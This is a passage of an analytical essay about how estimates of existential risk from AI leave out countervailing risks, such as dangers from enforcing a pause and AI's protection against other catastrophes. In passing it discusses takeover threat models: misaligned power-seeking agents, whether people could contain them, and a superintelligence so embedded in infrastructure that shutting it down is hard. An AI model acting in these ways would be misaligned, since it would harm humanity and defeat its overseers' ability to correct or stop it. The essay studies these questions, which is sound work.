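Many hours of debate had so little effect that the organisers wondered how far explicit arguments determine people's views. They mentioned motivated reasoning as one possibility but did not test it. They found that one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The organisers thought participants were more likely to treat a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of new evidence than to follow it out of conformity.

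A much larger study of public arguments found a similar division. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to break interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into conclusions and their premises. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The two sides differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what, and seldom over present facts or values. Koçak and colleagues drew no conclusions about motives, since the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that persuaded them.

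### One feeling, two judgments

A mental shortcut could lead both camps to misjudge countervailing risks even if neither has a motive to. People tend to rate risky technologies as less beneficial and beneficial ones as less risky. In reality, risk and benefit probably rise together, because societies rarely tolerate an activity that is very dangerous and of little use. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) proposed that people derive both ratings from a single good or bad feeling about a technology, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic.

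To test it, they gave 219 students at the University of Oregon short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives. Each student read about one quality, the same for all three technologies: high risk, low risk, high benefit or low benefit. The students rated both risk and benefit on ten-point scales before and after reading. One text described nuclear power's good safety record without mentioning its benefits. It lowered the average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61, as intended, but it also raised the average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02.

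Many individual students did not react this way. The texts moved the rating they were meant to move in only half of the 657 trials. In that half, the other rating moved in the predicted direction 45% of the time, stayed the same 31% and moved the opposite way 23%.

Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain, after publicly registering their analysis plan. The table shows how much the texts changed the rating they did not mention.

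| Subject of the text | Rating not mentioned | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Rise | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | Fall | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Rise | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held, but telling people that a technology brings little benefit did not make it seem riskier. The original experiment's results were also weak on that prediction. Efendic and colleagues stressed that neither experiment proves that feelings cause the effect. People may simply hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good".

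If the same thing happens with AI, it could help explain why estimates leave out forgone protection. The largest change came from texts about high risk, and people who study AI catastrophe read many such texts. They might then underrate AI's benefits, including its power to prevent a pandemic or a war, and see little harm in leaving those benefits out of an estimate. An engineer who reads mostly about the diseases AI could cure might likewise underrate its dangers. The heuristic could also apply to safeguards, making it hard for someone who thinks of a worldwide ban as a rescue to see it as dangerous.

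All of this evidence comes from studies of other technologies. The participants were students and online volunteers who rated benefits in general, and a one-point change on a ten-point scale cannot be converted into a probability of extinction. Participants also gave benefits lower ratings, whereas most AI estimates include no figure for forgone protection.

Another experiment by Finucane and colleagues suggests that the shortcut matters less for careful estimators. They asked 54 Australian students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants. Half the students had about five seconds per rating, and half had as long as they liked. For a typical item, the correlation between risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 under time pressure and only −0.12 without it. The affect heuristic therefore explains quick survey answers more naturally than it explains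 Carlsmith's long report or 80 hours of forecasting. Yet both the report and the forecasts also leave out countervailing risks.

### Motives on both sides

It is easier to show that somebody would gain from a one-sided figure than to show that the gain influenced the figure. Campaigners for a pause have an interest in leaving out both kinds of countervailing risk, because counting either one would weaken their case.

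The Harvard survey by Kestin and Soares, which they ran at Soares's own talk on the dangers of AI, is a documented case of leaving out the risks of intervention. But they were open about its wording, and they may have left those risks out simply because the survey was about AI risk.

Public support for a cause reveals little about motive either. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems. *Why They're Worried* (2023) reports on a survey of the earliest signatories' reasons for signing. Their reasons varied widely, and according to the report, not all of them were certain of an existential risk or agreed with every line of the letter.

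AI developers and investors have the opposite interest, because the more deaths and disasters they can say AI will prevent, the more dangerous any delay appears. Anyone who counts these benefits but ignores the danger from AI itself is as selective as a campaigner who does the reverse.

Companies have pressed for this kind of accounting in other fields. Rascoff and Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), cite a General Motors economist who in 2001 urged advisers to the American Environmental Protection Agency to adopt a method that converts the cost of regulation into deaths, on the reasoning that regulation makes people poorer and poorer people die younger. The economist proposed counting one death for every $7 million of cost, while many analyses used $14.7 million. For a rule that cost $700 million, the economist's figure gives a countervailing risk of 100 deaths, compared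 with about 48 using the other figure.

Government officials had already used the same reasoning. In 1992 the White House budget office held up a workplace health rule, arguing that the expense could put workers out of a job and so damage their health. Senator Edward Kennedy called this "Alice in Wonderland economics". The office backed down and let the rule proceed. Congress's auditors later concluded that it had misused this reasoning to get around a law that forbade it to weigh costs against benefits.

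These cases show that people with a stake in the outcome sometimes cite countervailing risks, or choose a convenient way of measuring them. They are not evidence about anyone in AI, where the pattern of omissions fits deliberate advocacy rather poorly. A campaigner who wanted the most alarming figure would also count the other catastrophes that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen thought AI could make more likely. Most published estimates omit those too, which suggests a narrow focus on AI catastrophe more than a plan to exaggerate.

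Employers and reputations are also poor guides to what people publish, though two examples can't settle the matter. Carlsmith gave a lower estimate while working for a funder of AI risk research than he did when he was about to join an AI company. Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the danger, wrote the paper on timing that counts ordinary deaths as a reason against delay.

### A bias in counting side effects

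The complaint that estimators ignore countervailing risks can itself be one-sided. Rascoff and Revesz accused Graham and Wiener's method of overlooking side benefits. One of their examples was the American limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, which were aimed at air pollution but also prevented many deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. An analyst who looked only for new dangers would leave out those prevented deaths and undervalue the limits.

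Rascoff and Revesz explained the bias by the method's history. The method gained ground during two American campaigns against regulation, one after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980 and the other after Republicans won Congress in 1994. Judges and scholars with no general hostility to regulation later adopted it in the same one-sided form. If this account is right, a method can stay biased even when it passes to people who never shared the motive that shaped it. The gross estimate of AI risk could have spread in a similar way, from people who feared AI to survey organisers who only wanted their questions to match earlier ones, though this is a conjecture.

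Graham and Wiener argued that side harms are likely to outnumber side benefits because organised groups push regulators to move risks onto people who have no voice, and no comparable pressure leads regulators to create accidental benefits. Rascoff and Revesz replied that opposing groups usually compete for influence, and that lobbyists have good reason to look for side benefits because these win allies. They also pointed out that the argument covers only harms to people other than those the rule protects. An existential catastrophe affects everyone, so Graham and Wiener's argument gives little reason to expect an AI safeguard to have more side harms than side benefits.

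The lives saved by exhaust limits are better evidence in this dispute than affiliations, which don't help settle it because each side had one that matched its conclusion. Graham had recently become head of the White House office that reviews regulations, and Revesz had represented environmental groups before the Supreme Court.

A fair count of an AI safeguard's effects would include the other dangers it reduces. In the earlier invented example, global monitoring had a gross gain of 6 percentage points, which fell to 4 after counting the added risk of tyranny. Suppose monitoring also calms an arms race and so cuts the risk of a civilisation-ending war by 1 point. The net gain is then 5 points, but someone who corrects the gross figure only for side harms will put it at 4.

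## What the published numbers become when countervailing risks are counted

Leaving out countervailing risks matters only if the omission is large enough to change a figure or a decision. Published work provides some of the numbers needed to check this. The main ones missing are the chance that a ban ends in tyranny and the share of other dangers that AI would remove, so all values used here for those two are illustrative.

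### Adding safeguard risk to Carlsmith's chain

By Carlsmith's 2021 figures, there is a 15.4% chance that the first three premises hold but premise 4 or premise 5 fails, so AI never takes over. Suppose that in a fraction f of these futures, humanity avoids takeover through a drastic safeguard, such as a worldwide ban with inspectors and mass surveillance. Suppose also that each such safeguard adds a probability c of some other existential catastrophe, such as permanent tyranny, compared with ordinary measures.

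Across these branches, drastic safeguards raise the chance of another catastrophe by an average of f × c, so:

increase in total risk = 0.154 × f × c

If f is 50% and c is 10%, Carlsmith's 5.1% rises by about 0.8 percentage points to 5.9%. If every escape required a drastic safeguard, c would have to reach about a third (5.1 ÷ 15.4) before the safeguards added as much risk as AI itself. If only half did, c would have to reach about two-thirds. These values are very high, so on his original numbers the correction is probably modest.

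A reader who thinks powerful agents are certain to arrive will want to change the first premise. This makes the correction larger in points but leaves it the same size relative to the AI estimate, because the first three premises multiply both. Dividing one by the other removes them:

increase ÷ AI estimate = f × c × (1 − p4p5) ÷ (p4p5p6)

With Carlsmith's values for the last three premises, this is 3 × f × c, or 15% in the example.

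The effect of his later increase to more than 10% depends on which premises he changed. If he came to think people were more likely to build dangerous agents, the two branches would grow to about 30% and the correction to 1.5 points. If he instead lost confidence that people could contain the agents, the branches would shrink to about 10% and the correction to 0.5 points.

The correction matters most for optimistic estimates. The table compares several estimates, keeping c at 10%. For Carlsmith and the superforecasters who judged his premises, it assumes that half the relevant escapes involve a drastic safeguard. The last three rows use imaginary estimators from *AI Survival Stories*, for whom the share of futures saved by a ban is already known.

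| Estimate | AI catastrophe | Saved by a drastic safeguard | Added risk in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 5.1% | 7.7% | 0.8 |
| The same, with the first premise certain | 7.9% | 11.8% | 1.2 |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 21% | 2.1 |
| Strong optimist | 0.01% | 9% | 0.9 |
| Moderate optimist | 6.25% | 25% | 2.5 |
| Pessimist | 65.6% | 9% | 0.9 |

An extra 0.9 points makes little difference to the pessimist's total, but it is 90 times the strong optimist's estimate of the risk from AI. The superforecasters' total triples if half of the escapes they forecast need a drastic safeguard. That share is probably too high for them, since they expected the agents to do little damage, but even a tenth would add 0.4 points to their estimate of 1%.

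Whether the risk of a panicked response counts for or against AI depends on the decision being made. In Carlsmith's chain, the safeguards at premise 5 come after AI has done a trillion dollars of damage. The risk is therefore a reason against building such systems today, but once the damage has happened, it is a reason against imposing a ban.

### Subtracting the dangers AI would reduce

Let A be the risk of an AI catastrophe and T the total existential risk in a world with advanced AI. If the catastrophes are mutually exclusive, dangers other than AI make up T − A. Suppose AI has cut those dangers by a fraction r. Without AI they would have been larger:

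risk without AI = (T − A) ÷ (1 − r)

The net estimate is T minus this quantity, which simplifies to:

net estimate = (A − rT) ÷ (1 − r)

AI's net effect on risk is zero when r = A/T, AI's share of total risk, because AI then prevents as much risk as it creates.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters' median estimates for extinction by 2100 were 0.38% from AI and 1% from all causes, so their break-even value is 38%. The experts' medians were 3% and 6%, which gives a break-even value of 50%. Ord put the risk from AI at one in ten and the total at one in six, which gives 60%. The table shows the net estimates, in percentage points, under different assumptions about AI's effect on other dangers.

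| AI's effect on other dangers | Superforecasters | Experts | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises them by a quarter | +0.50 | +3.6 | +11.3 |
| No effect | +0.38 | +3.0 | +10.0 |
| Cuts them by a quarter | +0.17 | +2.0 | +7.8 |
| Cuts them by half | −0.24 | 0 | +3.3 |
| Cuts them by three quarters | −1.48 | −6.0 | −10.0 |

A large cut implies that the world would be very dangerous without AI. In the bottom row, Ord's total without AI would be about 27%, and if that seems too high, the assumed cut should be smaller. Estimates of the total risk without AI are rare. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a 2023 essay on the effects of stopping AI, quotes Scott Alexander's view that without AI there is at least a 50% chance that within a century "we end up dead or careening towards Venezuela". That figure can't go straight into the formula because it includes collapses like Venezuela's, from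 which a country can recover.

The break-even values are rough because the medians for separate risks don't generally sum to the median for total risk, and the person with the median forecast for AI may not have the median forecast for total risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave high forecasts for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons, which makes the ratio more reasonable than it would be if the answers were unrelated. The experts' ratio is less reliable because its two figures come from different groups.

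The forecasts also mix futures with and without advanced AI, whereas the formula needs figures for a world that has it. Let q be the chance that humanity builds advanced AI. The risk of an AI catastrophe if it is built is A/q. At break-even, total risk is the same with and without AI, so it equals the published T in both cases, and the break-even value is A/(qT). If q is 80%, the three values rise from 38%, 50% and 60% to about 48%, 63% and 75%.

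AI would have to protect against other dangers remarkably well to reach those levels. Engineered pandemics make up a little under two-fifths of the risk Ord attributes to causes other than AI. If the mix of dangers were similar without AI, a technology that ended only that threat would fall well short. Timing also limits the benefit. If other dangers were spread evenly from 2022 to 2100 and AI ended all of them in 2050, the total risk from them over that period would fall by 64%. The 2026 panel of AI experts seems to have expected a net reduction close to zero.

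On the other hand, a forecast that stops at 2100 leaves out any protection AI provides afterwards. If the danger from AI comes in a single transition and the protection lasts for centuries, a longer horizon raises the total risk and lowers AI's share of it. The correction would still be negligible if Growiec and Prettner are right that AI is several orders of magnitude more dangerous than the other risks it might reduce. AI's share would then be close to 100%, and it would have to remove nearly every other danger to offset the risk it adds.

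### Safeguards that reduce other dangers

A safeguard can also prevent harm that it was not designed to prevent, like the exhaust limits that Rascoff and Revesz described. Controls on powerful AI might also stop terrorists or would-be dictators from misusing it, a danger that Carlsmith's figure leaves out. If a drastic safeguard lowers such risks by s, the correction becomes:

change in total risk = 0.154 × f × (c − s)

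To continue the example, suppose that f is 50% and that, in the futures with a drastic safeguard, misuse of AI would otherwise carry a 16% risk of existential catastrophe. The safeguard cuts that risk to 4% but adds a 10% risk of permanent tyranny, so the total risk from these two sources falls from 16% to 14%. An estimate that already included misuse would therefore fall by about 0.15 points, whereas counting only the risk of tyranny would have raised it by 0.8 points.

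The result depends on what the safeguard controls. Bostrom points out that a pause would prolong exposure to dangers from existing AI systems. He worries that systems just short of human level could spread the means to make new biological weapons or help start a major war. A ban on training new models would leave those systems in use, so s might be close to zero or negative. Worldwide control of the chips that run them would do more to prevent misuse, but would also give whoever controlled the chips more power.

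### The argument over an indefinite pause

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett estimated one of the missing inputs. He gave a 10–50% chance that society will impose legal restrictions that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years and have no fixed end. If every such restriction added a 10% chance of existential catastrophe, total risk would rise by 1 to 5 percentage points. The 10% figure is too high for some of these restrictions, because his definition includes licensing rules so strict that they amount to a ban.

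Barnett thought even a temporary pause could become indefinite. Researchers lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA fairly quickly, but Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium after the 2011 Fukushima accident became part of a plan to close all the country's nuclear plants. Nobody knew how to prove that an advanced AI system was safe, so if the law demanded proof, companies might be unable to supply it for decades or even centuries.

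Bostrom describes another way a pause could go on forever. People who are neither old nor ill have good reason to wait a few decades for safer AI, but by then a new generation may be in charge with the same reason to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent this unless a single power or an international body controlled the timing.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that the October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. The statement sets no end date, so the length of the ban would depend on how hard those conditions are to meet.

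Enforcement is the more alarming part of Barnett's argument. Countries have never managed to abolish tax havens, and the rewards for breaking an AI ban could be far greater. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945, so a ban that made hardware eleven times as expensive would lose its effect after three or four halvings, or about a decade. Better algorithms also reduce the computation required. By one estimate, the computation needed for image recognition halved every nine months, a rate that would cut it by a factor of about 10,000 in ten years. To stop this progress, governments would have to police ideas and small experiments as well as data centres.

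He concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state. He thought that state's culture might outlast the pause, its people might come to see stagnation as natural, and some other disaster could kill everyone over the following centuries. He did not find these last scenarios particularly plausible and gave them no probabilities. He also agreed that a global police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe. His judgment that an indefinite pause would probably do net harm therefore depends on his optimism about AI, which he based partly on how well GPT-4 seemed to understand human morality in 2023.

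One critic, replying under the essay, accepted for the sake of argument that an indefinite pause would require totalitarianism, but argued that people and governments would almost certainly end the pause rather than live that way. Calling for a pause would therefore hardly raise the risk of totalitarianism. Barnett answered that about a quarter of humanity already lives under closed autocracies, and that totalitarian states were enormously influential in the twentieth century. He also granted that AI might help totalitarian rulers, but thought that building a totalitarian state to stop them would be self-defeating.

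This disagreement can determine whether a pause lowers total risk. Suppose a successful pause would cut AI risk by 6 percentage points, and a global police state would have a 20% chance of becoming permanent. If the chance that the pause produces such a state is 60%, the pause adds 12 points of risk and does more harm than good. If the chance is 5%, it adds only 1 point, but the critic must then allow for pauses that collapse early. If early collapses halve the benefit to 3 points, the pause still lowers total risk by 2 points.

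Other replies question whether a long halt would need so much coercion. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses game theory to argue that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium. If so, they would have less reason to cheat than a tax haven does. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues from history that society can stop progress in one industry while growth and innovation continue in others. Such cases suggest that ordinary life could go on under a ban, but they are weaker evidence that a ban could be enforced, because few past technologies promised so much power to whoever broke the rules or became so much cheaper to build each year.

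Some people who fear AI also accept that a pause could last too long. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* reports that Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, considers the risk of overshooting real but far smaller than the risk of doing too little. The essay itself puts the chance of a universal pause that lasts indefinitely at more than 1%, and at less than 10% assuming that human-level AI is not too hard to build and civilisation survives its other dangers for a few decades. If "indefinitely" meant "permanently", that range would be close to a direct estimate of permanent stagnation, which is one kind of safeguard risk. The range is as high as many estimates of the risk from AI.

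### From estimates to decisions

A warning that AI is dangerous still holds after these corrections. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. A patient who hears that one in ten people die during the operation should look for a better surgeon, even if refusing the operation would be worse. Similarly, a 10% chance of AI catastrophe is worth reducing even if AI prevents an equal amount of risk elsewhere.

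Counting countervailing risks can greatly change how AI ranks against other dangers. If AI cut all other dangers by half, its net contribution on Ord's figures would be 3.3 points, the same as his probability for engineered pandemics, although his gross figure for AI is three times as high. But the net figure is useful only for deciding whether to have the technology. Technical research that made AI safe would remove the danger and keep the protection against other dangers, so its potential benefit is the whole 10 points. Donors can reasonably rank AI by the gross estimate when funding such research, but they need the net estimate when funding a campaign for a permanent ban.

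The gross estimate of AI risk limits how much other risk a pause can justify adding, because no safeguard can remove more AI risk than there is. Someone who puts AI risk at 1% should reject any safeguard that adds more than 1 percentage point of other risk, unless it has side benefits, while someone who puts it at 65% could accept one that adds much more, if it worked. Within those limits, the choice depends on how much the pause lowers AI risk and what else it changes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a detailed proposal for a long halt, similarly says that world leaders should weigh the risks and benefits of pauses of different lengths. The proposal would also restrict some AI research, which it presents as unfortunate but necessary.

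The same gross estimate can also lead to different views of a pause depending on how many countries take part. *We're Not Ready* favors a worldwide pause in work on more capable AI, including the necessary hardware and algorithms, until it is clear how to make further progress with negligible catastrophic risk. It expresses less certainty that a partial pause would be good.

Even an accurate net estimate would not determine who is entitled to accept the risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objected that Bostrom's paper on timing does not mention consent. He thought anyone planning to build superintelligence should first have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. Showing that AI slightly lowers total risk would not meet that demand.

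Countervailing risks matter most to the choice between a mild safeguard and a drastic one, because the two may differ more in the dangers they create than in the AI risk they remove. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, which defends a global pause, asks what happens after mild measures such as transparency rules and audits reveal that a system is too dangerous. An audit may prevent very little unless somebody has the power to stop the system, and that power carries part of the danger of a drastic safeguard.

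One of Bostrom's models can be used to compare pauses of different lengths. In it, safety research is assumed to move fastest just after a system is ready, when researchers can study the system itself. In one scenario, risk falls by 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. The table applies these rates to a system that starts with a 20% risk of causing catastrophe.

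| Length of pause | AI risk at launch | Risk removed by the added time, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | – |
| 4 months | 13.9% | 6.1 |
| 1.3 years | 10.5% | 3.5 |
| 6.3 years | 8.1% | 2.4 |
| 26.3 years | 5.4% | 2.7 |

The first 16 months of the pause remove 9.5 points of AI risk, and the next 25 years remove about 5 more. If other dangers add 0.1 points of risk a year, as Carlsmith assumed, those 25 years also forgo about 2.5 points of protection against them. Extending the pause from 16 months to 26.3 years therefore lowers total risk only if enforcing the longer pause adds less than about 2.6 points.

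A company far enough ahead of its competitors might manage the short pause alone, whereas the long one would almost certainly need worldwide enforcement. But the comparison depends on safety research quickly running out of easy gains. Someone who expects the decisive advances to take decades would see most of the benefit in the later years, and could reasonably accept a riskier safeguard to get it.

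## Which explanation fits the evidence

Counting countervailing risks can change a decision about whether to pause AI development, so it matters why estimators leave them out. Survey organisers could fix the omission by asking broader questions if narrow ones caused it, but if the cause was the estimators' own leanings, the new answers would be biased too. The four explanations overlap, but they lead to different predictions that can be partly tested against published work.

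| Explanation | Do opposite camps omit the same dangers? | Do authors count them when the question changes? | Do asteroid estimates have the same gap? | Do people raise the dangers in debate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the argument | Yes, if both use chains | Yes, if they also drop the chain | Yes, if the method is similar | Yes |
| Question asked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Difficulty | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, without numbers |
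| Interests and habits | No, each omits what hurts its case | No | Seldom | Only the side they help |

The last row describes motivated reasoning. The affect heuristic predicts much the same thing, because people who dislike a technology tend to underrate its benefits. Selection predicts only that worried people will publish more of the estimates.

### Low and high estimates of the same risk

Carlsmith's report allows an unusually direct comparison because people with very different views judged the same argument. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy asked readers of the report for rough probabilities, and twelve reviewers allowed it to publish their comments. Their overall estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 ranged from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares).

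The reviewers' main objections were about how AI might cause a catastrophe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who put the risk at 0.5%, thought people could correct misbehaving systems fairly easily, partly with help from other AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who put it at 65%, expected powerful agents by about 2030 and doubted that civilisation would respond well enough. An anonymous computer scientist, who put it below 0.001%, said the report neglected the links between misaligned AI and human misuse of AI. This objection came closest to raising a separate danger, although misuse of AI is also a danger from AI.

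Sceptics and pessimists therefore both left out AI's effects on other risks. Sceptics could have strengthened the case for AI by subtracting the pandemics it might prevent, and pessimists could have added the wars it might start. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because all twelve reviewers were commenting on one author's premises, and even those with strong motives had little reason to bring in anything else.

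Sceptics who choose their own subject are better evidence. As a reviewer, Thorstad had wanted a fuller argument for instrumental convergence among AI systems with different goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the case for power-seeking AI needs a strong version of that idea, and that none of the leading defences establishes one. If he is right, the gross estimate should fall, and he doesn't need to show that AI would protect anyone or that restricting it would be dangerous.

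*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) covers three arguments that critics make in the press. Critics say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, that measures against ordinary human error and malice would also prevent AI disasters, and that humanity will have many chances to stop a dangerous system. None of these arguments relies on the claim that AI could prevent other catastrophes, although that claim would help the critics' case. Critics who make the third argument also assume that refusing to build a system has no downside. In Steven Pinker's version, the way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one, which leaves open how anybody would enforce that worldwide.

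In reply, Swoboda and colleagues point out that a superintelligence might become so embedded in power grids and financial networks that shutting it down would cause widespread disruption. They use this to show that people might fail to stop the system, but they don't count the disruption as a harm to weigh against the risk of leaving it on.

The critics do mention one existential side effect of doomsday talk. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that such talk fuels an AI race between nations and so raises the risk of catastrophic conflict. Swoboda and colleagues report this, but their restatement of the argument as numbered premises is a small example of how a chain of premises can omit a danger that was in the original text. It leaves out the conflict because the conclusion under examination is that doomsday talk distracts from present harms.

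These three arguments are not a neutral sample of sceptical thought, because Swoboda and colleagues picked the ones they believed to be most popular, and Uuk is affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in 2023. Other authors fit the prediction about motives a little better, since each raised the danger that suited their view. Barnett, who was optimistic about AI, warned that a long pause might need a police state. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen were worried about AI and argued that it could make other catastrophes more likely. But Carlsmith, who is also worried about AI, described the dangers of enforcement at length.

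### When the question changes

Authors who ask about welfare or timing usually consider other dangers to some extent. Growiec and Prettner added them to the discount rate, Jones noted that he could do the same, and Bostrom listed longer exposure to them among the harms of a pause.

McAleese's work is the clearest example of how the question an author asks affects which risks the author counts. He observed that earlier researchers had mostly tried to predict when superintelligence would arrive, as if the date were fixed, and had paid less attention to which date would be best. To find the best date, he needed an estimate of total risk.

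That need also affected which gross estimate he used. He had two surveys of experts, which put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 18% and 5%, and Ord's estimate of 10%. He chose Ord's partly so that he could compare the risk from AI with Ord's estimates of other existential risks. A reader interested only in the danger from AI would not have needed those other estimates.

McAleese's use of a figure for the risk of an engineered pandemic counts against difficulty as the main explanation, because that risk is no easier to estimate when the subject is timing. Open Philanthropy had also told Carlsmith's reviewers that it preferred even rough probabilities to words like "plausible". People asked for rough probabilities seldom leave out a number just because it is a guess.

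However, the estimates that addressed the new question included only one countervailing risk, forgone protection. Neither McAleese nor Carlsmith put a number on the risk that enforcement would lead to tyranny, which may be because that risk is hard to estimate.

The authors also chose their own questions. Someone who already thinks about pandemics and nuclear war is more likely to write about the best time to build AI, so the interest in other dangers may have come before the choice of question. This objection applies less to Carlsmith, who wrote about both the probability of an AI catastrophe and the case for slowing down, but he is only one author.

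### Asteroids and nuclear war

Asteroid risk is a useful comparison because it lacks the rival camps of the AI debate. Astronomers who search for asteroids depend on public money and may gain from public concern, but few people would lose a fortune if governments prepared to deflect an asteroid.

In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) made an ordinary estimate of the danger. They simulated the orbits of 5 million objects at least 140 metres wide over 150 years, and three hit the Earth, a chance of 4 in a billion per object per year. They multiplied this by the roughly 22,800 such objects thought to exist and got 0.000091 impacts a year, or about one every 11,000 years. One more or one fewer simulated impact would have changed the result by a third.

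A spacecraft has already shifted the orbit of a small asteroid moon, so people could probably prevent an impact with enough warning. One estimate of asteroid risk comes with this caveat, but it has no term for any danger created by the means of prevention. The risk chapter of the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) is similar in scope, calculating the risk from the orbits of undiscovered objects, their masses and the damage they would do. The organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament likewise asked about pathogens as a single cause of extinction.

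Asteroid defence could itself be dangerous, because one way to deflect a large asteroid is to set off a nuclear explosive near it. Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank, asked in *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* (2019) whether a nuclear deflection programme would lower or raise risk overall. He reasoned that if other methods were available, nuclear explosives might be necessary only for the largest and most imminent collisions, which are very rare. He weighed this against the programme's possible effects on nuclear disarmament and on the chance that somebody uses nuclear weapons in a war.

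Baum could not reach a firm conclusion. Nuclear weapons might make war more destructive, but they might also deter countries from starting one, so even the direction of the effect is unclear. In GCRI's summary of the paper, he wrote that he expected a net increase in risk but had low confidence in this.

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid at about one in a million per century, a thousandth of his figure for nuclear war. On these estimates, a deflection programme that removed the whole asteroid risk would still do net harm if it raised the nuclear risk by more than a thousandth of its current level.

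An older worry is that anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. According to *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, an essay on small solar system bodies such as asteroids and comets, people sometimes called this "Ivan's Hammer" during the Cold War, and the astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the idea in the 1990s. The essay doubts that guessing which future weapons will matter is a good way to set priorities. Ord thought such a self-inflicted impact was extremely unlikely, but possibly still a bigger risk than a natural one.

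Asteroid research also has narrow estimates of the danger and a separate, much smaller body of work on the dangers of the remedy. Interests may still play some part, but the gap can evidently arise without strong ones. The asteroid case doesn't distinguish well between the other three explanations, because all three apply. The question is narrow, the calculation multiplies a few components together, and the political side effects are hard to estimate.

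Baum's later work suggests that specialisation is part of the cause. In 2019, people at a planetary defence conference treated him as an expert on nuclear weapons, and people at a later United Nations conference on nuclear weapons treated him as an expert on planetary defence. GCRI's *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions*, which summarises his 2021 paper, says that the two communities rarely share their expertise and that analysis across different risks is very scarce.

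The same paper also noted that astronomers who warn governments about incoming asteroids lower the risk of nuclear war, because a military might otherwise mistake an exploding asteroid for a nuclear attack and retaliate. Baum listed seven past events that could have led to this kind of mistake, including a 2018 explosion above the Bering Sea with the energy of 173 kilotons of TNT. An estimate that covers only collisions leaves out this benefit along with the dangers.

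Baum named advanced AI and global government as examples of the same kind of trade-off. AI could reduce several risks while creating new ones, and a global government could improve cooperation while making totalitarian rule more likely. Baum, who studied risks to humanity in general, had noticed both kinds of countervailing risk by 2019.

### AI as a protector in public debate

If estimators omit the benefits of AI only because of how surveys and calculations work, people should still mention those benefits in conversation. Koçak and colleagues studied a large sample of long interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, covering April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models separately analysed each guest's arguments about AI, and a third compared the two analyses and decided on the final version. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation.

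The models then grouped the arguments by causal story, which produced 38 optimistic stories and 32 pessimistic ones for existential risk. The table lists the stories most relevant to countervailing risk and the most common story on each side.

| Story | Side | Arguments | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity | Pessimistic | 14 | 12 |
| No credible near-term path to superintelligence | Optimistic | 10 | 10 |
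| A few organisations or states use AI for authoritarian control | Pessimistic | 7 | 7 |
| Advanced AI solves other existential threats | Optimistic | 6 | 5 |
| Other catastrophic threats deserve attention first | Optimistic | 5 | 5 |
| Fear of doom leads to harmful restrictions | Optimistic | 4 | 4 |
| Survival requires halting AI development | Pessimistic | 1 | 1 |

Some speakers in the debate did argue that AI would reduce other existential risks, and they mentioned nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change. The story ends with the judgment that AI is more likely to save humanity from self-destruction than to cause it, which is a net estimate without a probability. But the claim that AI would reduce other risks accounts for only 6 of the roughly 100 optimistic arguments in the catalogue. Optimists more often said that the danger was remote.

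All six arguments were on the optimistic side, but this is weak evidence of motivated reasoning because the method makes that pattern likely anyway. The models labelled each conclusion by its attitude to AI and kept the premises that supported it. If a pessimist admitted that AI might prevent a pandemic but thought the danger greater, the catalogue would probably omit the admission.

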